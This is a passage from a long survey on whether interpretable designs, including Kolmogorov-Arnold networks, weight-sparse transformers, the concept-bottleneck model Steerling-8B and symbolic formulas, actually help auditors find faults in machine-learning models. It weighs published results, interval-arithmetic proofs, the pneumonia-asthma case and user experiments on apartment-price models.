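where X is the concentration of microbes and S that of the substrate. From 12 simulated runs with slight noise, the program found

0.25·X·S / (S + 103.51)

This formula reproduced the test runs closely, but it leaves out the term that slows growth when there are many microbes. The microbes never became numerous enough in the data for this to matter much. X started at 0.4 or less and could reach only about 7 before the substrate ran out. At S = 50, the recovered formula overestimates the growth rate by 5% when X = 6 and by 82% when X = 100. An engineer who used it to design a denser culture would expect far too much growth.

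### Too many edges to read

A large KAN is hard to read even if it is easy to train. For example, a KAN with two hidden layers that recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, 10 outputs and an edge function between every pair of nodes in neighbouring layers.

| Width of each hidden layer | Edges from the pixels | Edges between hidden layers | Edges to the outputs | Total |
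|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50,176 | 4,096 | 640 | 54,912 |
| 256 | 200,704 | 65,536 | 2,560 | 268,800 |

If a person took one minute to inspect each curve, the smaller network would take 114 eight-hour days and the larger one 560. A program could name the curves much faster, but someone would still have to understand the resulting formula. In the smaller network, the full formula for a single digit would contain about 3.2 million references to pixels (64 × 64 × 784). Pruning could remove many of the network's edges, but it would have to remove almost all of them to leave a formula that a person could follow.

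In *Neural scaling laws and evolution of learnable activation functions of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, Čadež, Lee and Kim (2026) trained networks of these sizes on images of clothing and handwritten digits. They also estimated a material's physical properties from images of its magnetic patterns. They cropped these images from 100 by 100 pixels to 28 by 28, partly to reduce the number of edge functions.

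One type of KAN has edge functions that combine splines with bell-shaped curves, and the functions it learned varied widely. Čadež and colleagues note that each function might still have a symbolic description, but conclude that there are too many to analyse one by one.

They found more hopeful results with Gottlieb-KANs, which build their edge functions from a family of polynomials. On the digits, all the curves in a layer had nearly the same shape, apart from their height and sign. This held for networks with hidden layers of 64 and 256 nodes, and it became clearer with more training data. On the magnetic images, they confirmed the pattern with a measure that equals 1 when every curve in a layer is a multiple of a single shape. The measure stayed close to 1 while the prediction error fell by several orders of magnitude.

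This suggests a much shorter description. If s is the shared shape and a_{ji} is the height of the curve from input i to node j, every edge function in the layer is approximately

φ_{ji}(x) ≈ a_{ji}·s(x)

and node j computes Σ_i a_{ji}·s(x_i). A reader would need to name only three shapes, one for each layer of edges, instead of 54,912 curves.

Like a layer in an ordinary neural network, a layer of this kind applies one curve to all its inputs and then takes weighted sums. Most of what the network has learned is in the 54,912 heights, which are no easier to interpret than ordinary weights. Naming the three shapes would also reveal little about the data, because they were largely present before training. The paper's abstract describes a transition to "stable, interpretable symbolic forms" as the dataset grows, but its detailed results show that training mainly changed the heights.

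Čadež and colleagues are more convincing about prediction. Their networks kept improving with more data, although progress on the digits and clothing slowed once the datasets were large. For the smallest spline-based network on the digits, ten times as much data reduced the error by about 68% before the slowdown and by about 22% after it. Their conclusion that KANs can scale up may therefore be right for accuracy, but it doesn't follow that people can still read the larger networks.

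### Are Kolmogorov-Arnold networks more accurate?

If KANs were much more accurate than ordinary networks, people might use them even if they couldn't read them. *KAN* reported large advantages on small scientific problems in 2024, and *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) made a fairer comparison later that year. With typical settings (cubic splines with five intervals), a KAN needs 11 parameters for each connection, while an ordinary network needs one. Yu and colleagues therefore compared networks with the same number of parameters, and then networks that required the same amount of arithmetic.

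When Yu and colleagues compared KANs and ordinary networks with equal numbers of parameters, KANs did better on seven of eight tasks that involved fitting a known formula. With equal amounts of computation, the two were about even on these tasks. Ordinary networks did better on six of eight tabular datasets, all eight image datasets, both audio datasets and one of two text datasets. The result on the other text dataset depended on how the networks were matched.

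Yu and colleagues then put spline curves into the ordinary networks, which matched or beat the KANs on every formula task. The splines therefore explain most of the KANs' advantage, and the separate curve on every edge, which makes a KAN's diagram readable, adds little accuracy.

Newer comparisons give mixed results. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) found that KANs were more accurate than ordinary networks on 9 of 12 tabular datasets, and by an average of 1.8 percentage points across all 12. But on most of the datasets they gave both types hidden layers of the same width, so the KANs had about 16 times as many parameters. The KANs also took far longer to train. On a set of emails, for example, they took almost two hours, compared with three seconds for the ordinary network. These results don't contradict those of Yu and colleagues, who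 gave both types the same resources.

Tuning can also determine which type of network does better. Hashimoto, Murata and Ogiwara (2026), in *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark*, compared KANs with ordinary networks in more than a thousand training runs on a problem from nuclear physics. With default settings, KANs seemed far better, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers tuned the ordinary network's learning rate and activation function. KANs still needed fewer parameters, but ordinary networks did at least as well given the same computing time. The researchers think that differences in tuning explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies.

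In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026), a KAN predicted the air pressure on a wing section slightly less accurately than an ordinary network. The KAN was much smaller, but ordinary networks of about its size did just as well. The KAN's training was unstable, and its accuracy depended heavily on its settings.

These studies give little reason to choose a KAN for accuracy alone, except perhaps on small problems that resemble formulas. The main reason to use one is therefore its readability, which declines as the network grows.

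### Formulas in place of network layers

Someone auditing a large model might try to replace only some of its layers with formulas. GPT-2 small, the language model in Mahale's experiment, illustrates the size of this task, although it is tiny by current standards. It has 12 blocks, each with a feed-forward part that expands 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reduces them to 768 again.

Replacing the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small with KAN layers of the same width would create about 57 million edge functions. At 11 parameters each, these would need about 620 million parameters, five times as many as the entire original model. Yu and colleagues' results on text give no reason to expect better predictions, and nobody could inspect that many functions.

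Searching for a short formula to replace each feed-forward part has a different limit. A formula with 35 symbols can contain at most 18 variables, because it also needs operators to join them, so it would have to ignore at least 750 of the 768 inputs. Each of the 768 outputs would also need its own formula. With 768 variables and a dozen operations, about 10¹⁰¹ strings of this length are possible.

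An exact formula for each output already exists, because the feed-forward part consists of sums, multiplications and one fixed curve. The formula contains more than two million products of a weight and an input. It matches the network exactly, changes only if the weights change and omits nothing, but it is far too long for a person to work through.

Cranmer and colleagues could replace the modules of their graph network with formulas because, before training, they had limited the messages between modules to two or three numbers. GPT-2 small has no such narrow point between its blocks. Its builders would have had to design one in from the start, for example by keeping most of the network's connections at zero or by passing its predictions through named variables.

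## Language models built to be interpretable

Two teams have built language models under constraints meant to make them readable. One keeps most of a network's weights at zero, which yields circuits. The other, the company Guide Labs, routes predictions through named concepts, which yields a list of concepts with a number for each. Neither design yields a closed formula, so both test the wider claim that design can make large models auditable and bear only indirectly on symbolic readout.

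### Transformers with most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) studies the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers copy information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly all weights are nonzero, so a single neuron may read from and write to 2,048 channels.

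To prevent this, their training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron may then have only a handful of connections.

The models were trained on Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of a program. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

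For each task, a pruning program searches for the smallest circuit that still reaches a loss of 0.15, equivalent to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. It freezes everything outside the circuit at its average value, so only the circuit can respond to the prompt. When Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models that predicted Python code equally well, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged the full model's performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

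The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The researchers used a circuit for nested lists to predict mistakes. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets would give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. The researchers therefore expected the model to close too few brackets at the end of a long nested list. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment led to too many closing brackets.

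This is good evidence that a readable circuit can expose a fault, but the circuit was hard to isolate. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced it without a specific task in mind.

Removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The researchers have not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. For comparison, GPT-2 small, from 2019, has about 124 million weights.

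Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this "a terrible cost". Modern chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in sparse models break up those blocks. At these rates, a training run that takes a day for a dense model would take three months to almost three years for a sparse one.

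Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will be able to build a leading model this way. They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones, and they trained some sparse models together with bridges, which convert activity between the two. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in a dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second attempt on a different task had a weaker effect.

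Dense models may also be easier to trace than their builders assumed. Researchers often analyse them with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split a model's activity into more readable features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers can serve as a set of features as sparse as those from autoencoders. An auditor without access to a sparse model can therefore analyse a dense model's neurons instead, although this still gives only an after-the-fact explanation.

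### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) therefore tests whether a short rule can predict, across all kinds of text, when a single weight matters.

Researchers set one weight to zero and record the passages where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and proposes up to 100 rules for where the weight matters, written as short Python functions. One weight, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". To test a rule, a program restores the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't.

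Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, those positions account for 90% of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions leaves an increase of 0.0008, they account for 20%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions.

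The study covered the sparse Python model and three others. Two of these, one sparse and one dense, came from *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) and had the same architecture and training set of simple stories. The third was Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on a broad mixture of text. The table shows the share of nonzero weights whose rule passed on new text.

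| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, and the sparse one had about six times as many explainable weights. The difference grew under the stricter test because many rules for dense models had passed the looser one by luck. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The abstract's range of 12% to 31% matches neither column.

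Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also write that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have explanations, because they count a weight of zero as explained. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest have a rule, then 99.15% of all weights count as explained, almost all of them because they are zero. An auditor needs to understand the 1% that are not zero, because only those weights contribute to the model's output.

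The share of explainable weights could be higher than the table shows, because the rules use only nearby tokens and can't describe a weight that matters only inside an open string. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable rule. But a rule only predicts when a weight matters, so an auditor would still have to find out what the weight does in those cases.

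### How Steerling-8B divides a prediction

Guide Labs took the other route with Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026). The company has a commercial interest in the results. In *Introducing Clarity* (June 2026), Plant and Guo announced a platform that runs on Steerling-8B and invited potential partners to get in touch. Both also helped write the research paper.

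Steerling-8B contains a concept bottleneck, a layer that is meant to force predictions to pass through variables with human-readable names. The layer sits between the transformer and the output. By that stage, the transformer has summarised each position in the text as a list of numbers, h. An ordinary model would multiply h by a list of weights W_y to get a score for each possible token y. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

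h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from 33,732 named concepts. Each concept has a learned vector and an activation between 0 and 1, and k is the sum of the vectors multiplied by their activations. The second part, u, works the same way for about 100,000 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. The score for token y is then

k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

The first term also splits exactly into one contribution per named concept. If a concept about contracts has an activation of 0.8 and its full vector would add 3 points to the score for "liable", the concept contributes 2.4 points.

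The names come from an automated process. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with about 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags, and the language model named the groups and helped merge near-duplicates. The developers then trained a smaller model to label the whole training text. A language model rated the relevance of the smaller model's labels on new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, so Steerling-8B learned its concepts from rather noisy examples.

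Several training penalties give the three parts different roles. One applies when the model fails to detect the labelled concepts, another trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the labelled ones miss, and a third discourages overlap between the two. Training also drops the residual at random, so that the output can't always depend on it. Sometimes the correct labels replace the model's concept activations, which makes it harder for a concept to carry information beyond what its name describes.

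### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept layer makes a model less accurate by training many small models with and without it. Some were ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, and others were diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. The training runs covered a thousandfold range of computation, C. For each type of model, the researchers fitted a curve in which the lowest achievable loss is proportional to C^α, so a more negative α means that loss falls faster as computation increases.

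| Design | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| One token after another | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

The researchers conclude that interpretability carries a small, fixed penalty that does not grow with scale. The fits support the claim that it does not grow, within the tested range. For diffusion models, a thousandfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 39% with concepts and 31% without. But the penalty is not fixed, because the two curves have different exponents and the gap between them changes with scale.

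Most of the faster improvement probably comes from the experiment's design. Every model carried the same list of concepts, which took up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This put the small models at a disadvantage that shrank as model size increased. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this, and the trend did not continue in their own large model. Extending the fitted curve predicted a loss of about 2.25 for Steerling-8B, but the actual loss was 2.72. A curve that levels off came closer, at 2.61, but the level it approaches is very uncertain (90% interval from about 0.14 to 2.47), so it is a poor guide to much larger models.

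Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison covered seven benchmarks, according to Guide Labs' web page *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the model also beat the 2023 models LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B with less computation.

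The 10% gap combines any effect of the concept layer with the effects of differences in training data and design between Steerling-8B and the other models. Steerling-8B also had problems unrelated to its concepts. After its main training, it scored 29.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. The developers blamed a schedule that hid too much of the text, and a short trial with a better schedule and different data raised the score to 41.6%. Isolating the concept layer's effect would require a second 8-billion-parameter model trained in the same way but without that layer.

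Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves with scale. All four of their measures improved with more computation, but three of them closely follow penalties that training already minimised. The full training run was less smooth, with overlap between the named and unnamed concepts rising sharply in its final third. The finished model's overlap was 1.55, while one fit had predicted 2.16 and another 0.62.

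*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al., 2026) reports that its interpretable language models match equivalent opaque ones, and calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design". Steerling-8B is evidence against that claim for at least one design. Its developers tried removing the residual so that the concepts would account for every prediction, but they kept it because the model became much less capable without it.

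### Do people recognise the concepts?

A concept's name is useful only if people understand it the way the model uses it. To test part of this, Madsen and colleagues showed nine people lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, without showing them the label. The participants judged 55% of the lists to form a recognisable concept, 27% to be borderline and 17% to be incoherent.

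In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The automatic labels scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other participants. Names of related but wrong concepts scored 2.72 or 2.08. The automatic labels therefore describe the word lists well, at least as well as people do.

The first round covered 100 concepts, about 0.3% of the total, and the second only about 0.1%. A larger limitation is that the word lists came from the labelled training text, so the results concern the labels and not what Steerling-8B learned from them. To test the model itself, the developers asked a language model to compare each concept's name with the tokens that the concept's learned vector favours most. The average match was 3.77 out of 5. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that a concept means what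 its name says, because a concept called "medical advice" could favour medical words and still become active in a novel about a hospital.

### What an exact sum leaves unexplained

Since the residual is h − k − u, the three parts always add up to h, whatever the concepts mean. If someone replaced every concept vector in the finished model with random numbers, the residual would change to compensate and the scores would stay the same. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts' names are right.

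The residual lets part of each prediction bypass the concepts, although Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* promises that "every prediction must go through concepts". To measure how much goes through the concepts, Madsen and colleagues add up the absolute values of the three terms and calculate the share that comes from k and u. This share averages 87.6% for Steerling-8B. The figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show on its own whether the named ones contribute a large or a tiny share.

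Suppose a model is answering a loan application and has to choose between two words:

| Word | Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "approve" | 2.0 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| "refuse" | 2.2 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 9.8 |

Concepts account for 88% of the score for "approve", but named concepts account for only 20%. The named concepts favour "refuse", and the model outputs "approve" because of the residual. An auditor who read only the named contributions would wrongly expect "refuse", even though every number in the table is exact.

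Naming the unnamed concepts afterwards would be the kind of explanation the design was meant to replace. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* points out that a model's activity can be split along infinitely many directions, and that no ground truth favours one split over another. The concepts that Steerling-8B learned without labels have the same ambiguity.

Even the named part depends on h, which an ordinary stack of transformer layers computes. About 96% of the model's parameters, or 7.7 billion, lie outside the concept layer. If a concept about tax fraud contributes heavily to a reply, the sum does not show why the model detected tax fraud in an innocent letter. Steerling-8B can also estimate which words in the prompt mattered by comparing them with the hidden tokens used in its training, so it doesn't need an artificial blank that it wasn't trained on.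 This could direct the auditor to a suspicious sentence, but not to the steps in the layers that produced the mistake. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

A named concept can also contain information that its name doesn't indicate, a problem known as concept leakage. In one example, a concept called "sports" also contains information about gender. The sum would correctly show how much "sports" contributed, but not that gender was involved. The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises the concern that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. This concern is partly misplaced because the concept vectors do enter the scores, but whether they do so with the meanings on their labels is still an open question.

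Barbiero and colleagues propose a stricter standard, that the concepts alone should determine the output. Steerling-8B does not meet it, because two prompts could activate the same concepts to the same degree and still lead to different words if their residuals differ.

### Auditing the two designs

An auditor first needs the explanation to agree with the model people use. This is doubtful for sparse transformers because the pruned circuit is a different network from the full model. Drori repeated the pruning experiments on three English tasks and found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of them, with a weaker result on the third. But pruning also produced a circuit for a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit had about 30 nodes and was more than 95% accurate, while the sensible version of the task, choosing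 "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

Some parts also changed their function. One node separated questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the full model. Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. Drori set the pruned parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values, which may produce more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which the supposedly irrelevant parts take values from other text.

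Steerling-8B's sum always matches its output, but the names given to its concepts may not be accurate. One way to test a name is to add the concept's vector to the model's activity and see whether the text changes as expected. Madsen and colleagues did this for 72 concepts near the end of the main training. The concepts appeared in the text somewhat more strongly than when the prompt described them, but the quality of the writing fell by more than a third. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, a problem the researchers link to rarer concepts. They included this kind of vector addition in the next stage of training.

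The company's claims about training data need more caution. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) offers to trace a harmful output to "specific training documents that shaped it". The research paper claims only that the retrieved documents are similar to the output, and explicitly does not claim that they influenced it. The search also relies on another model's representation of the documents. An auditor could use the search to find related material, but not to establish where a behaviour came from.

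Another weakness is that pruning the same model twice can produce different circuits. Drori ran the pruning program 100 times on one sparse model, changing only the random start and the order of the data. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second. Of the 77 runs that reached the required accuracy, many produced circuits that used only the second method, which fails whenever the genders match. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it can't have been relying on that method. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

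Madsen and colleagues argue that their design avoids this because every retrained model uses the same list of concepts. This helps auditors compare versions, since concept 500 keeps its name. But retraining can give the same name a different vector and a different share of the prediction, and the unnamed concepts have no labels to match them across versions.

Both designs allow some useful checks. Each of the three circuits that Gao and colleagues examined by hand took a researcher about a day. At that rate, their 20 simple tasks would take about a month of work, and a modern language model performs far more than 20 tasks. A program can easily calculate Steerling-8B's sums, but nobody can review 33,732 contributions for every token. A person could look at the largest few and let software search the rest for forbidden concepts.

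Coverage is the hardest requirement to meet. In principle, anyone can inspect the whole of a sparse transformer by listing its remaining weights, but the explanations cover only a few tasks and a minority of those weights. Steerling-8B's explanation covers every token it produces, but only the last step of the calculation, and only part of that step is labelled.

Suppose an auditor has to confirm that an applicant's gender does not affect a model's advice about loans. Steerling-8B's list includes 38 labels for demographic references, and a program can add up their contributions to every reply. A large total would be a clear warning, but a total of zero would not prove that gender had no effect, because information about gender could pass through the residual, an unnamed concept or a named concept with a different label. To rule that out, the auditor would have to change the applicant's gender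 in the prompt and compare the replies, which works just as well on an ordinary language model.

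## Whether a written-out model helps people find its faults

Suppose an auditor has a formula that is short, agrees with the model in use and stays the same after retraining. Programs can prove some properties of such a formula, but only those that someone has thought to state. For everything else, the auditor depends on people noticing that something looks wrong.

### Proving properties with interval arithmetic

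A program that evaluates a formula at millions of points can still miss a point where the formula fails. Interval arithmetic avoids this by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if x lies between 1 and 4 and y between 2 and 5, then x + y lies between 3 and 9.

Suppose an insurer sets premiums, in hundreds of dollars, with the formula r²/(d − 1). Here r is a risk score between 1 and 4, and d is the deductible, between 2 and 5 thousand dollars. A program works up through the formula's tree:

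| Expression | Range |
|---|---|
| r² | 1 to 16 |
| d − 1 | 1 to 4 |
| r²/(d − 1), the premium | 0.25 to 16 |
| 2r/(d − 1), the premium's slope as r rises | 0.5 to 8 |

The slope is never below 0.5, which proves that the premium rises with risk for every combination of inputs in these ranges, including those for which the insurer has no data.

Now suppose the insurer starts offering deductibles as low as zero. The range of d − 1 becomes −1 to 4, which contains zero, so the program warns of a possible division by zero. The formula does divide by zero at a deductible of $1,000, and it gives negative premiums below that. Tests on past customers could not have revealed this, because all of them had deductibles of at least $2,000.

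### Why the bounds get looser

Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable in a formula as if it could have a different value. Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021), in *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, give the example of x − x, which is always zero. If x lies between 1 and 4, the method returns a range from −3 to 3.

The same thing happens with x/(x + 1). For x from 1 to 4, its true range is 0.5 to 0.8, but dividing the range 1 to 4 by the range 2 to 5 gives 0.2 to 2. If someone rewrites the function as 1 − 1/(x + 1), x appears only once and the program computes the exact range.

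Loose bounds can also prevent a proof. The usual rule for the slope of a fraction gives

((x + 1) − x)/(x + 1)²

The numerator is always 1, but interval arithmetic puts it between −2 and 4, so the program can't rule out that the function decreases. This means interval arithmetic can reject a good formula. Sampling can make the opposite error and accept a bad one.

Longer formulas usually repeat their variables more often, and each operation passes on the slack from the operations beneath it. This is a particular problem for formulas read from KANs, because the expression for one hidden node may appear several times.

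Kronberger and colleagues mention two remedies. The first is affine arithmetic, which tracks how intermediate results depend on the inputs, so x − x comes out as zero. The second is to split the ranges. Cutting the range of x into four equal parts is enough for x/(x + 1), because the numerator then stays between 0.25 and 1.75 in every part. But with 20 variables, cutting each range into four gives about a trillion combinations.

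An auditor could also apply interval arithmetic to an ordinary neural network, since it consists of weighted sums and fixed curves. But each input reaches the output by many paths, which loosens the bounds just as repeating a variable many times in a formula does. A short formula is more likely to give bounds tight enough to prove something.

### Building the checks into the search

Shape-constrained symbolic regression applies these checks while it searches for a formula. The user states requirements, such as a minimum output or a slope that is never negative. Kronberger and colleagues tested two versions. One gives the worst possible error score to any candidate that interval arithmetic can't show meets the requirements, so that candidate is rarely used to produce new ones. The other keeps rejected candidates in a separate population and breeds them to reduce their violations.

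The researchers used 19 known equations, each with and without noise, and four real datasets. They ran each program 30 times per problem and checked the final formulas at a million random points. Without constraints, the formulas usually broke the requirements on all but the easiest problems, and even slight noise made violations more likely. With constraints, they usually met them.

One dataset came from tests of friction plates. Specialists expected friction to fall as pressure and temperature rise. Many of the unconstrained formulas approached infinity near a temperature of zero, and the best-fitting ones showed friction rising slightly with pressure. The constrained formulas behaved as the specialists expected, including outside the range of the training data.

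The extra knowledge generally made predictions less accurate, although Kronberger and colleagues had hoped it would improve them. Genetic programming with fitted constants had a lower typical test error without constraints on 32 of the 42 problems. On one of the friction measures, the constraints raised its error from 5.4% to 7.8% of the target's variance. Some constrained runs returned nothing better than a constant. The researchers don't know the main cause, but they suspect that loose bounds led the program to reject good formulas.

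They also fitted polynomials under the same constraints. These were more accurate than the constrained formulas, and their error on that friction measure was only 1.8%. But on a problem of average size, such a polynomial can have more than a thousand terms, so a model can meet its stated requirements and still be far too long to read.

### How a readable model exposed the asthma problem

The best-known case for readable models involves a fault that nobody had thought to check for. In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a program that learned readable rules produced a strange rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

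The rule accurately described the data, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Suppose 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% matches the records, but if doctors use it to decide whom to send home, they will send home patients with asthma, whose risk of death would then be 20%. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because those with asthma had received intensive care too.

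The researchers knew how to correct the way the neural networks treated asthma, but they rejected the networks because they might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that just by changing the weight on asthma.

About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a more flexible additive model. It had one curve for each of 46 variables and a heat map for each of ten pairs of variables, and it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also had lower risk because they received earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such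 As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, notes that the rules from the 1990s had missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease.

The plots also exposed problems in the records. Risk hardly changed for heart rates between 40 and 120, which looked odd until the researchers found that the data contained no heart rates in that range. For 91% of patients, hospital staff had entered a zero, which meant that the heart rate was either normal or not measured.

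This is good evidence that a readable model can prompt questions nobody had asked, but weaker evidence that only a readable model can. Someone who suspects a problem with the asthma variable can switch it on and off in a neural network's inputs and watch the prediction change. A program could do the same for every yes-or-no variable and give doctors a list of those that lower the predicted risk. Nobody compared that approach with reading the curves.

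Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the model by deleting or redrawing the asthma curve, but related variables, such as wheezing, could still carry part of the pattern. Chang and colleagues found that equally accurate additive models can have contradictory curves, so the problem might not have been visible in another model.

The approach becomes harder to apply as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They showed only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. That helps a doctor understand those predictions, but an auditor would miss a fault in any of the other terms.

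### Experiments with apartment prices

The pneumonia case has no control group. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four controlled experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight variables, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

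The model with two variables added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price was far too high because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000.

People who saw two coefficients were the best at guessing the model's predictions, and people who saw eight were the worst. Seeing the coefficients did not help people correct the model's mistake, and it often made them worse at it:

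| Experiment | Participants | Design | Correction by people who saw the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Smaller |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | About the same |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants received a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller without the warning, about the same with it |

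A person can therefore be good at simulating a model, in Lipton's sense, and still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. Being able to calculate the model's price may also have fixed that number in people's minds, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which dropped the guessing step. The warning helped both groups and removed the difference between them.

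Seeing the coefficients did not help people with ordinary apartments either. People who saw a model's two coefficients followed it no more closely than people who used an eight-variable model with hidden coefficients. On average, participants would have done better by copying the model's prediction than by adjusting it.

Having a model could also make people's estimates worse when the model was wrong. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model gave better estimates than people who had one. Among those who had one, people who could see its coefficients did worse than people who couldn't.

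### What experts make of formulas

Researchers in symbolic regression have rarely tested whether a written-out equation helps people find a model's faults. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) finds that most of these researchers equate interpretability with sparsity, meaning equations with few terms, which they can measure without asking anyone to read an equation.

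An exception is the competition that de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues describe in *SRBench++*, which extends the SRBench benchmark. Programs produced formulas to predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State two weeks ahead. An expert in infectious diseases then rated each formula from 1 to 5 on the statement "I trust this model". The program uDSR came first, and its formula for deaths was close to a weighted sum.

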